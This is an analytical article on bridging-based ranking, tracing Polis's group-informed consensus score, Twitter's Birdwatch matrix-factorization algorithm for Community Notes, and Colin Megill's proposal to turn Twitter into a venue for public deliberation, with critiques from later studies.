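# Colin Megill on bridging-based ranking: from Polis to Birdwatch, Community Notes and AI feedback

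## Polis and its measure of agreement across groups, 2012 to 2021

Bridging-based ranking orders posts, comments or proposals by how well they win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Social media platforms have mostly used engagement-based ranking, which orders content by the clicks, replies and shares they expect it to draw. A post that one side shares with approval and the other with disgust can rank high on engagement but low on bridging. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, coined the term "bridging-based ranking" in 2022. By then Polis, software for large public consultations, already had a score based on the same principle.

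Colin Megill founded Polis with Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren after Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring, and they first released it in 2012. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, the design has its origins in Occupy and the Iranian protests of 2009 and 2010, and the developers made the code open source in 2016 at the request of Taiwan's government. The main description of the method is the paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). Megill is its last author, so its claims about the software's success are the makers' own account.

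### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a question and usually some starting statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. Small and colleagues left out reply threads because threads make it easy for a few people to take a discussion off topic.

Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where +1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that statement received. It also drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a threshold its makers call somewhat arbitrary.

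A table with a hundred columns is hard to picture, so Polis reduces it to a flat map by principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Each participant gets two coordinates, and people who vote alike sit close together. Those who have voted on few statements land too near the middle, because the averages filled in for their missing votes carry no information about them. Polis corrects for this by multiplying their coordinates by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the total number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. For someone who has voted on 25 statements out of 100, this doubles the distance from the centre. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that principal component analysis was not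 a tool for this sort of binary data.

Polis then uses k-means clustering to find opinion groups on the map. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. Polis tries values of k from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares participants' distance from their own group with their distance from the others. Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number has scored best four times in a row, which keeps the display from flickering. The procedure doesn't use the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without changes, and it doesn't use participants' party, age or job.

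Since 2018 Polis has, by design, given more exposure to statements that are new, that help to place people on the map, or that have already drawn agreement. Gelauff (2026) calculated in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, that after ten votes a statement everyone has agreed with carries 121 times the weight of one everyone has disagreed with, other things being equal. Popular statements therefore collect votes faster, and an early run of rejections can leave a statement with very few votes. A software bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

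### Group-informed consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis scores each statement for agreement across them. Small and colleagues call the score group-aware consensus; the more common name is group-informed consensus. For a group g and a statement c, let A be the number of agree votes and N the number of all votes, passes included. The estimated agreement rate is

P(g, c) = (A + 1) / (N + 2)

and the score of the statement is the product of these rates over all the groups:

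Group-informed consensus(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × … × P(gₖ, c)

The added 1 and 2 correct for small numbers of votes. With no votes, the estimate is 1/2. Three agreements out of three give 4/5 rather than 1, while 90 out of 100 give 0.89, so a statement cannot reach the top on three early agreements alone.

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates has a different effect from counting everyone who agrees. Suppose group A has 70% of the voters in a conversation and group B has 30%, with enough votes that the correction no longer matters.

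| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 0.39 |

Statement X wins a plain vote, but statement Y scores more than twice as high on the product, because group B's rejection of X lowers X's score however strongly group A supports it. The measure is meant to do this. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, presents the measure as a guard against the "tyranny of the majority", because a single small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

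The formula does not include the sizes of the groups. Splitting the same people into more groups also lowers the scores. If 70% of every group agrees, the score is 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. A score can therefore be compared meaningfully only with others from the same conversation and grouping, and the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the results can vary significantly depending on how participants are grouped.

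### Taiwan and Bowling Green

Polis became known through a dispute over Uber in Taiwan. Civic programmers from the g0v network (pronounced "gov zero") had set up vTaiwan, a process for public consultation on new regulation. In the summer of 2015, they used Polis to ask how Taiwan should treat Uber. Small and colleagues count close to 2,000 participants, about 100 of whom wrote nearly 200 statements; Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives the number of participants as 3,000. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After this moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

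Participants fell into two groups, for Uber and against it, and that division accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The next axis, which seemed to track attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. Yet both groups wanted liability insurance, fair rules and safe rides. Whether they agreed depended largely on how a statement was worded. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. The groups disagreed on whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that fair regulation was important. Small and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a poll with fixed questions could easily have shown the disagreement and missed the common ground.

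According to Shareable, the points of consensus from Polis helped to set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Mu-Heng Wang of the transport ministry told the meeting that he had come to listen as well as to state the official position, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015). In an interview, Audrey Tang, who took part in vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, summed up the consensus as requiring Uber to pay taxes, display its registration and provide insurance. UberX, the company's service with private drivers, had not yet met these requirements at the time of the interview. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2016), the ministry was still pressing Uber in December 2016 to accept regulation and pay tax and insurance, and an amended law was on the way. Tang later said that under the settlement, Uber operates as a registered taxi fleet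 and does not undercut the meter, while taxis need no longer be yellow and may raise fares at busy times.

Small and colleagues write of Polis "directly affecting legislation", but the sequence of events supports the narrower claim that Polis found terms both supporters and opponents of Uber could accept, and that those terms resemble the ministry's later demands. A transport ministry might well have asked for tax and insurance without any consultation, and the government and Uber took more than another year to settle the matter.

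A much larger exercise took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where Warren County was preparing a plan for 2050. *We Asked. You answered* (Innovation Engine, 2025) reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes between 14 February and 17 March 2025. They submitted about 4,000 ideas, and the average participant voted on about 131 of them, or 3%. An AI tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, organized the ideas into topics. The public report lets readers sort the ideas by overall agreement rate, which is not the cross-group score.

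Here too, Polis informed decisions that other people made. Volunteers in eight working groups reviewed the results, combined them with their own discussions and wrote recommendations. The BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) drew nine priorities for the county's governing body from these recommendations. The organisers stored no demographic data, which made it difficult to tell who was taking part and who was not, as the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* noted while voting was still open. Opinion groups do not solve this problem, because Polis can only find divisions among the people who take part.

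### The trouble with a single set of groups

Group-informed consensus depends entirely on how participants are grouped, and the groups are less reliable than they look on a map with coloured outlines. Gelauff found that about 75% of reports showed exactly two opinion groups. The software always finds at least two, so it will divide even a public that broadly agrees. Each new calculation also starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number in 70 of 112 conversations, a higher one in 33 and a lower one in 9. He could not reproduce the reported clusters from the exported data, and he recommends that organisers run their own analysis after a conversation closes.

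Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *The Structure of Bridging*. People who divide one way over Uber may divide differently over the minimum wage or the environment, and any single partition hides the other divisions. Their most striking example uses votes collected during the 2007 French presidential election, with voters free to approve of any number of the 12 candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, was approved by 47% of voters, and his supporters were spread across the political range, but the Polis method ranked him eleventh.

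They also find that the product behaves oddly when the groups differ in size. For a fixed number of supporters, it is highest when the number in each group is as equal as possible, even if the approval rates then differ. Suppose again that the groups hold 70% and 30% of the voters, and that 60 people out of 100 approve of a statement. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If instead 30 people in each group approve, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the product rises to 0.43. Polis would therefore rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that has a majority in both.

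Whether this is a fault depends on the definition of a bridge. If a bridge consists of links between people on opposite sides, the product ranks the statements correctly, because 30 supporters in each camp make 900 cross-camp pairs, while the even split's 42 and 18 make 756. The ranking is wrong if a bridge means that both camps accept the statement to the same degree. Remesh, another deliberation platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so it ranks the even split first.

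Blair and colleagues propose a replacement for each view. Pairwise disagreement, which follows the first, uses no fixed groups. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it adds up the share of all statements on which the two voted differently. Two supporters who differ on half of the statements add one half to the score, and two who vote alike on everything add nothing. The result is the same as splitting the voters by each statement in turn and averaging over all the splits. The score therefore no longer depends on one partition, and Bayrou ranks first in the 2007 data. In the 70/30 example, however, approval rates of 43% and 100% still score higher. That result changes under their other family of scores, the p-means. These average the approval rates on the two sides of each split, with a setting for how heavily the lower rate counts, and are highest when the rates are equal.

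To test the effect of missing votes, Blair and colleagues took the complete French data from 2002 and 2007, hid part of it, and checked how well each method could recover the ranking it gave with all the votes. Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean did this well, but the Polis score got noticeably worse once less than half of the votes were visible. When they hid votes in the pattern that Polis's own selection of statements would produce, the Polis ranking correlated negatively with its full-data ranking if few votes were visible. The median Polis dataset in the public collection they used contains 15.5% of the possible votes, well within the range where the Polis score did poorly.

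The comparison may be unfair to Polis, however. The French elections had 16 and 12 candidates, and the simulation kept the rule that drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. At 15% visibility a voter has about two votes left, so the rule removes nearly everyone before the clustering begins. In Gelauff's collection the median conversation had 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant, well above the threshold. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the Polis score on sparse data, but the short list of candidates probably made the collapse larger.

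### Does bridging reward vagueness?

Blair and colleagues also ran the three methods on a real Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. Pairwise disagreement gave the top rank to a statement that something needed to be done about income inequality and that the measure was "a good if imperfect start". The statement had 72% approval, and agreeing with it commits nobody to very much. A common worry about bridging-based ranking is that the easiest way to please both sides may be to write a sentence that each can interpret as its own view. Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes less weight, but only when using statements to divide voters, which would not directly lower a platitude's own score.

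Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expecting it to be right. They define a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit or prohibit in particular cases, so a pleasant phrase such as "a welcoming environment" is ambiguous. Language models wrote the cases, invented a varied panel of raters and supplied the raters' judgments. The researchers then compared each statement's ambiguity with its bridging score, which was the agreement rate in whichever of the two opinion groups agreed with it less. They used four Polis datasets, one from the Uber consultation and three from conversations on climate policy in Austria's national citizens' assembly, the Klimarat.

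Ambiguity was not significantly associated with bridging in any of the four datasets, and none showed a stable positive link across different minimum vote counts for including a statement. A separate dataset, from a British experiment in which an AI system drafted common positions for small groups, gave a similar result. As the drafts became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were lukewarm or neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

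This is the best evidence on the question so far, but it is fairly thin. The simulated raters matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48) on 20 university speech policies, and Dong and colleagues did not compare them with human raters on the Polis statements. The analysis is correlational and does not account for statement length. It also does not address the related complaint that a clear statement can score high on bridging because hardly anyone opposed it to begin with, as might happen with a demand that drivers carry insurance.

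## How Twitter's Birdwatch took up the idea and changed it, 2021 to 2022

Polis gives people a ranked list of statements and leaves the decisions to them. Twitter needed a score that would determine by itself whether a correction should appear under a tweet. It opened Birdwatch, its system for user-written corrections, as a pilot in the United States on 25 January 2021. Contributors could attach a short note to any tweet they thought misleading, and other contributors rated the note helpful or not helpful. According to Inquirer Technology's *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation*, Keith Coleman, the vice president in charge, wrote at the launch that notes would eventually appear on tweets "when there is consensus from a broad and diverse set of contributors".

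Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the magazine Asterisk, that the pilot started with 500 people, while most experiments at Twitter then began with 1% of all users. The notes appeared only on a separate site, and the team talked about putting an animated dumpster fire at the top of the page to prepare visitors for what they might find.

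### The 84% rule

The first scoring rules simply counted votes. According to Poynter (2021), the website of a journalism institute, a note at first needed only three ratings, 50% of them positive, to be classed as helpful. After the YouTuber Tim Pool tweeted that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, a contributor added a note that supported him, citing a Time article out of context. The note scored 0.68, so Birdwatch classed it as helpful. On 17 February 2021 Twitter raised the thresholds to five ratings and 84%. The note lost its helpful status, and only 126 of nearly 2,700 notes met the new standard.

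The higher threshold still depended only on how many people rated a note helpful or unhelpful. Four helpful ratings out of five make 80%, which fell short, so a note with five ratings needed all five to be helpful, and any five people who shared an opinion could supply them. Opponents had even more power, because it took 5.25 helpful ratings to offset each unhelpful one, so 16 critics could hold back a note that 83 people had found helpful.

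The raters were also not a neutral sample. In *Birdwatch*, the Twitter team's paper on the system, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report that people who followed a tweet's author were significantly more likely to write and rate notes on that tweet. *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023) summarises an analysis of the pilot data by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand, which found that contributors were more likely to judge tweets from the other political side negatively and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful. Twitter also published the ratings and the scoring code, so anyone who wanted to organise a vote could work out how many ratings they would need.

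By the summer, Twitter was preparing a remedy. Poynter (2021) reported in July that the ranking already considered how helpful a user's previous notes had been, and would soon include users' ideological perspective. The new algorithm launched publicly on 3 March 2022, when Twitter began showing notes to a small random group of ordinary users. Poynter (2022) found that the algorithm's code had by then grown from fewer than 20 lines to hundreds. Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* explained that a note now needed helpful ratings from contributors with different perspectives, which Twitter inferred from their past ratings and not from demographics.

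### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The new algorithm uses matrix factorization, which approximates a large, mostly empty table of ratings using a few numbers inferred for each person and each item. Streaming services use the technique to predict which films a customer will like. Birdwatch's table had a row for each rater and a column for each note, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. After 45 weeks, contributors had written 15,368 notes and 7,544 raters had given 160,677 ratings, which filled about one cell in 720.

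Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating that user u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global average, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater's leniency, iᵤ, is high for someone who approves of nearly everything. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ for the rater and fₙ for the note, place both on the main line of disagreement. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, iₙ, is the part of the note's helpfulness that neither viewpoint nor leniency explains. Twitter wanted to discount people's approval of notes from their own side, so it used the note intercept as the score. The score measures how far above the global average the note would rate with someone of ordinary leniency who is at zero on that line, where viewpoint makes no difference.

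The algorithm adjusts all the hidden numbers together until its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. Raters who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends of the scale, without anyone labeling them as left or right.

For an example, let the global average be 0.5, every rater's leniency 0, and every rater's viewpoint factor either +1 or −1.

| Ratings of the note | Helpful share | Note's viewpoint factor | Note intercept |
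|---|---|---|---|
| Nine +1 raters say helpful, one −1 rater says not helpful | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Five +1 raters say helpful, five −1 raters say not helpful | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raters on both sides all say helpful | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

A note with 90% support would have passed the 84% rule. Here a viewpoint factor of 0.5 accounts for every vote, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the supporters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the lone critic, which leaves nothing for the intercept to explain. Four more supporters on the same side would not change the score. When both sides approve, viewpoint cannot explain the ratings, so the intercept has to account for them.

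The real algorithm adds regularization, a penalty on large values, which matters most when all the ratings come from one side. If ten +1 raters call a note helpful and nobody else rates it, an intercept of 0.5 fits the ratings as well as a viewpoint factor of 0.5. Wojcik and colleagues add to the squared prediction errors 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, so explaining the approval by viewpoint adds a smaller penalty. With these penalties, and the raters held at +1, the note's intercept is about 0.08.

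Birdwatch counted a note as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. The standard for helpful notes was strict, since only about 6% of notes in spring 2022 reached even 0.30. Wojcik and colleagues accepted missing some good notes because they thought showing bad ones was worse.

They also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, they dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and people whose own notes had done badly. This removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filter is meant to keep careless and hostile raters from affecting the scores, but it can also remove raters who often dissent because they hold a view that few other contributors share.

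### A continuous scale in place of opinion groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups before it calculates group-informed consensus. Birdwatch instead places raters on a continuous scale, which Wojcik and colleagues stress as the difference from earlier methods. Nobody has to choose a number of groups, and a small change in position does not turn a rater near the middle into a full member of one camp. Polis also fills in missing votes with averages, while Birdwatch fits its model only to the ratings people gave, a sensible choice when more than 99% of possible ratings are missing.

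Like the Polis score, the note intercept can rank a note with uneven support above one with even support. In the simplified setting above, without penalties, the intercept equals the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5. A note that 43% of one side and 100% of the other find helpful therefore scores 0.21, while a note that 60% of each side find helpful scores 0.10. The publication threshold guards against this, because an intercept of 0.40 requires an average approval rate of 90%, which is impossible if either side falls below 80%.

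The scale has only one dimension. Adding a second reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, so Wojcik and colleagues left it out, though they expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. The algorithm can therefore treat a one-sided vote as broad agreement if people are divided in a way the scale doesn't capture. For instance, people at opposite ends of the left-right division might share a dislike of vaccines. Blair and colleagues' objection to a single partition in Polis applies here in a milder form.

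Coleman defended the design to Gizmodo in September 2022, saying that the most popular note does not automatically win because support has to come from people who have disagreed in the past. Megill, Barry and Small (2022) similarly argue in *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square* that people who coordinate their votes over time move to the same part of the opinion space and stop looking diverse. However, *Gaming Consensus*, a later analysis of the matrix factorization that X and Meta use, found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold.

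### Twitter's own tests

Twitter tested the notes on random samples of its users, leaving out Birdwatch contributors. One group saw a tweet alone and another saw the same tweet with its note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with the note and rated how helpful the note was. The December 2021 survey covered 38 notes and had 7,387 respondents, and Twitter used it to compare the 84% rule with several possible replacements.

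| December 2021 survey | 84% rule | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in agreement with the tweet | 22% | 41% |
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 71% | 75% |
| Republicans who found the notes helpful | 35% | 47% |

This is the paper's only direct test of bridging against a supermajority, and the result is less certain than the table suggests. Each method selected its own notes, and therefore its own tweets. The regression results imply that, without a note, about 32% of respondents agreed with the tweets behind the new matrix factorization algorithm's notes, compared with 23% for the older 84% rule, so the new algorithm's notes had more mistaken belief to correct. The estimate of their effect on agreement also came from only 1,081 respondents, compared with 4,027 for the older rule. Among Republicans, the gain in helpfulness was 12 percentage points, but the margin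 of error on the new algorithm's figure was just as large.

The April 2022 survey tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes, with 15,935 respondents. This time people who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with the tweet, with no significant difference between the parties. Effects often shrink when researchers retest the winner of an earlier comparison on new material, so 26% is the safer figure. Although the algorithm relied on agreement between contributors with opposite rating histories, 78% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with 48% of Republicans.

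The result also depends on what respondents were asked. When they judged whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether they agreed with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people can accept a factual correction and still call a tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. That may be right, but their surveys did not test it.

Twitter then measured behaviour on the site. Between 27 July and 27 September 2022, 20% of US users could see notes that had passed the threshold, and about 2.4 million people in this group looked at a tweet with a note for at least a moment. Across three two-week periods, they liked such tweets 28% to 34% less often than the control group did and retweeted them 28% to 30% less often. In the middle period, they retweeted on 0.30% of views, compared with 0.42% in the control group. This is strong evidence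 that the notes reduced sharing, but it doesn't show whether bridging picks better notes than another rule would, because the control group saw no notes at all.

In October 2022 Twitter made the notes visible to everyone in the United States, and in November it renamed the system Community Notes.

### How much did Birdwatch owe to Polis?

In November 2022 Megill and colleagues wrote that Birdwatch "builds on Polis' algorithms, methods and concepts". The only work they cite for this is the Birdwatch paper, in which Wojcik and colleagues make a more modest link. They name Polis as one of a limited number of existing applications of bridging, along with a "bi-partisanship leaderboard" of Twitter users whose tweets both Democrats and Republicans liked, and then explain how their method differs from Polis. In the acknowledgements they thank an advisory board and several academics, but not Megill.

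The best evidence that Birdwatch drew on Polis comes from Jay Baxter, who led Birdwatch's machine learning work. Carl Miller reported in WIRED in November 2022 that Baxter had described Polis as a "major inspiration" and had met Megill for lunch in Seattle. The remark is credible because an engineer has little reason to give a small nonprofit credit it did not earn. The lunch is weaker evidence, since it could have shaped the choice of algorithm only if it took place before November 2021, when the team was already scoring notes with several versions of matrix factorization for the December survey.

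Baxter later emphasized the role of testing. In the Asterisk interview, he said the team had wanted from the beginning to find notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful, but it had no data at the start and could not know which algorithms would work. As ratings came in, the team built and compared several methods and spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, the algorithm Google uses to rank web pages by their links. The bridging algorithm did best in the tests. Baxter and colleagues never mention Polis in the interview, though the interviewer did not ask about earlier systems.

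The mathematics also draws on recommender systems. Wojcik and colleagues credit earlier work in that field with the idea of describing users and items by hidden factors, and cite Simon Funk's 2006 post about his entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings. Baxter had worked on recommender systems at Twitter before Birdwatch. The team's own contribution was to take a method for personal recommendations and use its viewpoint factors to remove personal taste from the score.

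Polis and Birdwatch therefore share the principle of inferring people's viewpoints from their votes and then rewarding what people with different viewpoints both support. Baxter's remark makes it likely that Polis helped suggest this principle or encouraged the team to pursue it. The scoring formula did not come from Polis, and the evidence does not fully support Megill's word "algorithms". Audrey Tang made a stronger claim, calling what appears to be Community Notes "directly inspired" by Taiwan's work with Polis, but Tang knew that work as a user of Polis and had no part in building Birdwatch.

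Megill told WIRED that Birdwatch was a "profound breakthrough" in scaling. The praise was reasonable, because a Polis conversation maps opinion on one question at a time, while Birdwatch could place a rater on its scale using notes about any subject, even if that person had rated only a few dozen. But the algorithm was developed on a pilot with fewer than 8,000 raters, and Wojcik and colleagues still listed regularly recalculating scores for a much larger table of ratings as an unsolved problem.

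## Megill's plan for Twitter as a place for public deliberation, 2022 to 2026

Birdwatch used bridging only to select corrections. Aviv Ovadya wanted platforms to rank whole feeds this way, and he named the approach in a working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center in early 2022. Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) set out the full argument in May.

### Ovadya's case against engagement-based ranking

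Ovadya regards a ranking algorithm as a reward scheme for anyone who wants an audience, because people can convert attention into money, status and power. Alarming and hostile posts hold people's attention whether or not they are true. Engagement-based ranking gives these posts more reach, so politicians and journalists learn to produce more of them, and careful work loses its audience.

For this reason Ovadya rejected two popular remedies. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. Letting users choose their own ranking algorithm helps careful readers, but a politician can still gain by provoking everyone else. He proposed favouring content that diverse audiences react to positively, including on divisive subjects. Given two articles about immigration, a platform would promote the one that helps opponents understand each other, even if the other kept people scrolling longer.

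His examples were Polis, Birdwatch, the United Nations' use of Remesh in Libya, and signs that Facebook had tried ranking comments by their appeal across audiences. These made it plausible that software could find statements with broad support, but none tested his larger claim that different rewards would change what politicians and journalists produce. He also acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much ranking contributes to division.

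Ovadya also gave reasons why a company would adopt the idea. Advertisers might prefer a calmer site, regulators might ease their pressure, and moderation might cost less (Meta was paying one contractor more than $500 million a year for it). But he thought some forms of engagement might fall at first, and that managers whose pay depends on business metrics might not take the risk.

Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objected to the working paper, arguing that a democracy may need some of the conflict that bridging would reduce. For example, a campaign for a right that most people still oppose would score badly. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust, which leaves room for "productive conflict". This answers the objection to the goal, but Polis and Birdwatch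 measure approval rather than understanding, so the campaign would still score badly on both.

*Bridging Systems* also places feeds, consultation tools and human facilitation in one framework. Ovadya and Thorburn treat ranking as a way to allocate attention when there are many posts and few slots. A system predicts the effects of each possible choice, combines the predictions into a score and fills the slots with the highest scorers. The same description fits Polis when it selects the next statement to show a participant, and a facilitator who decides who should speak. In this framework, bridging is a matter of degree, because engineers can give cross-group approval more or less weight relative to engagement.

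Ovadya and Thorburn leave open several problems that matter for any attempt to extend Birdwatch. Nobody knew whether ordinary feeds contain enough posts with support from opposing sides to make a difference, or whether rewarding such posts would just promote uncontroversial ones, such as cat videos. People might learn to write "bridging-bait", and left and right might agree on a prejudice against a minority. Ovadya and Thorburn also ask whether opinion groups or a continuous scale represent disagreement better, how much engagement a platform would lose, and whether bridging can work on decentralized networks.

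### "Coherent Mode"

Megill and colleagues published "Coherent Mode" in November 2022, the month after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and opened it with Musk's remarks about making the site a "digital town square". They saw misinformation as a test case for a system that people could use to deliberate on any subject. Millions of people chose topics on Twitter every day, but their arguments rarely produced anything an official could use. Polis produced readable maps of opinion, but it had to recruit participants for each consultation because it had no user base of its own. They planned to combine the two in five steps: activation, sampling, deliberation, reporting and distribution.

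A deliberation could start after a burst of activity in one area, or when an elected official asked for the public's view and promised to receive the answer. A language model would also track local topics and suggest some of them to randomly chosen users, whose upvotes could open a deliberation. This would let the public set the agenda, which the organiser normally sets in a Polis consultation.

Twitter would then recruit participants in layers. The base would be a demographically balanced random sample of people from the area. Other layers would include people directly affected by the issue, experts, officials and anyone else who wanted to take part. In a San Francisco dispute, one of the paper's examples, the mayor and city council could form one layer and specialist lawyers another. A journalist could report separately what the random sample agreed on, what the lawyers thought of it and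 how the mayor responded. To find experts whom a random sample would rarely include, such as airline pilots, software would analyse the profiles of each account's followers, and panel members could vote out anyone who did not belong.

The layers address a weakness of Polis, whose results describe only the people who take part. However, a random sample of Twitter users is not a random sample of residents, and balancing it would require demographic data that Birdwatch deliberately did not use.

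For the deliberation itself, Twitter would need a table of votes like the one in Polis. Megill and colleagues considered three interfaces for filling it.

| Interface | What people vote on | What Twitter would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Notes attached to a tweet, possibly anonymous | Remove the questions about misinformation |
| Replies | Ordinary replies to a tweet | Feed likes and downvotes into the Birdwatch algorithm |
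| Topics | Tweets on a local topic from a set period | Select the topic and tweets automatically, and decide where the conversation ends |

They recommended notes for a first trial because the change was small. They considered topics the least safe option because it would automate the choice of question, the opening statements and the moderation, and they wanted people to check the results. Replies would feel most natural to users but would bring back the threads that Polis had deliberately left out. The votes on a reply also come from whoever scrolls that far, whereas Polis chooses which statement each participant sees next.

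After a fixed period, the Birdwatch algorithm would rank the statements, and Twitter would publish a report that could list them from most widely supported to most divisive. Participants who felt the report represented them could sign it as joint authors of a special tweet and send it to the officials responsible. Megill and colleagues argue that people in power "cannot refuse" such results, because the public and the press can see them. This is the weakest part of the plan, because officials can easily ignore results they did not ask for. Even in Taiwan, where the transport ministry took part, the Uber dispute went on for more than a year. The version in which an official commits in advance looks much more promising.

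The plan's defence against organised voting is that coordinated accounts drift together on the map of viewpoints. This works against accounts that do little besides vote together. But an organiser could have accounts vote on opposite sides of most questions and coordinate only on the few that matter, which would hardly change their positions on the map. Requiring a verified phone number would make such accounts more expensive, and reporting the random sample separately would limit the damage.

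Megill and colleagues also hoped developers would build similar tools for decentralized networks, and named ActivityPub and the AT Protocol, on which Bluesky runs. Bluesky has since started experimenting with letting users add context to posts (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, *Auditing the Auditors*, 2026), but that is closer to Birdwatch than to a deliberation.

### What Meta and X did instead

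The large platforms copied the notes without the deliberation. In January 2025, Tech Policy Press recounts, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes. It began testing them with X's open-source technology and now offers them on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. When Meta considered expanding notes to other countries, it asked its Oversight Board for advice. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the board found that notes could improve online discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but warned of the risks in repressive countries and during conflicts and some elections.

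X came closer to Megill's idea in June 2025, when it began a pilot to find ordinary posts liked by people who usually disagree. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), X used early likes to pick posts, then asked selected Community Notes contributors about them, for instance whether a post was funny or helped unify people on a polarizing subject. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm. Keith Coleman, by then X's vice president of product, said that X's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues" and that the pilot could change the world.

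Social Media Today quotes X as saying that ratings in the test would not affect a post's reach, although they might later help to "spotlight" posts with cross-group support. X said in an update on 24 July 2025 that the test still involved a small, random group of contributors, according to The Express Tribune. X is not publicly known to have released results or extended the test to ordinary feeds since then.

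Even a full launch would have covered only one part of the plan. A feed that promotes widely liked posts has no question to settle, no sample of residents, no report and no official to receive it, and no platform is known to have built those parts. Moon reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) that X began to favour such replies in July 2026. Megill's version would instead have raised replies that opponents also supported.

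### Few notes, and fewest on polarized topics

Community Notes is therefore the best available test of the plan's central assumption, that a bridging algorithm can find common ground among a platform's users on any subject. It publishes few of the notes people write. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that found more than 90% never appear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, calculated a publication rate of 10.85% from 2.33 million notes, excluding those with fewer than five ratings. They sorted about a fifth of the notes into ten topics by keyword, and publication rates varied widely among the topics.

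| Topic | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

Community Notes contributors agree most readily about fraud, a subject few people would need to deliberate about. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) studied a year of data for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and concluded in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* that the features that make Community Notes credible and collaborative also limit it on high-stakes or polarizing subjects.

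There is a good reason for the rule, however, because a correction that only one side accepts does little for people on the other side who believed the post. Baxter and colleagues developed the notes for both audiences, showing prototypes to hundreds of people across the political spectrum, who appreciated specific wording and cited sources. Lowering the threshold would get more notes published on Gaza or immigration, but many of them would persuade only readers who already doubted the post.

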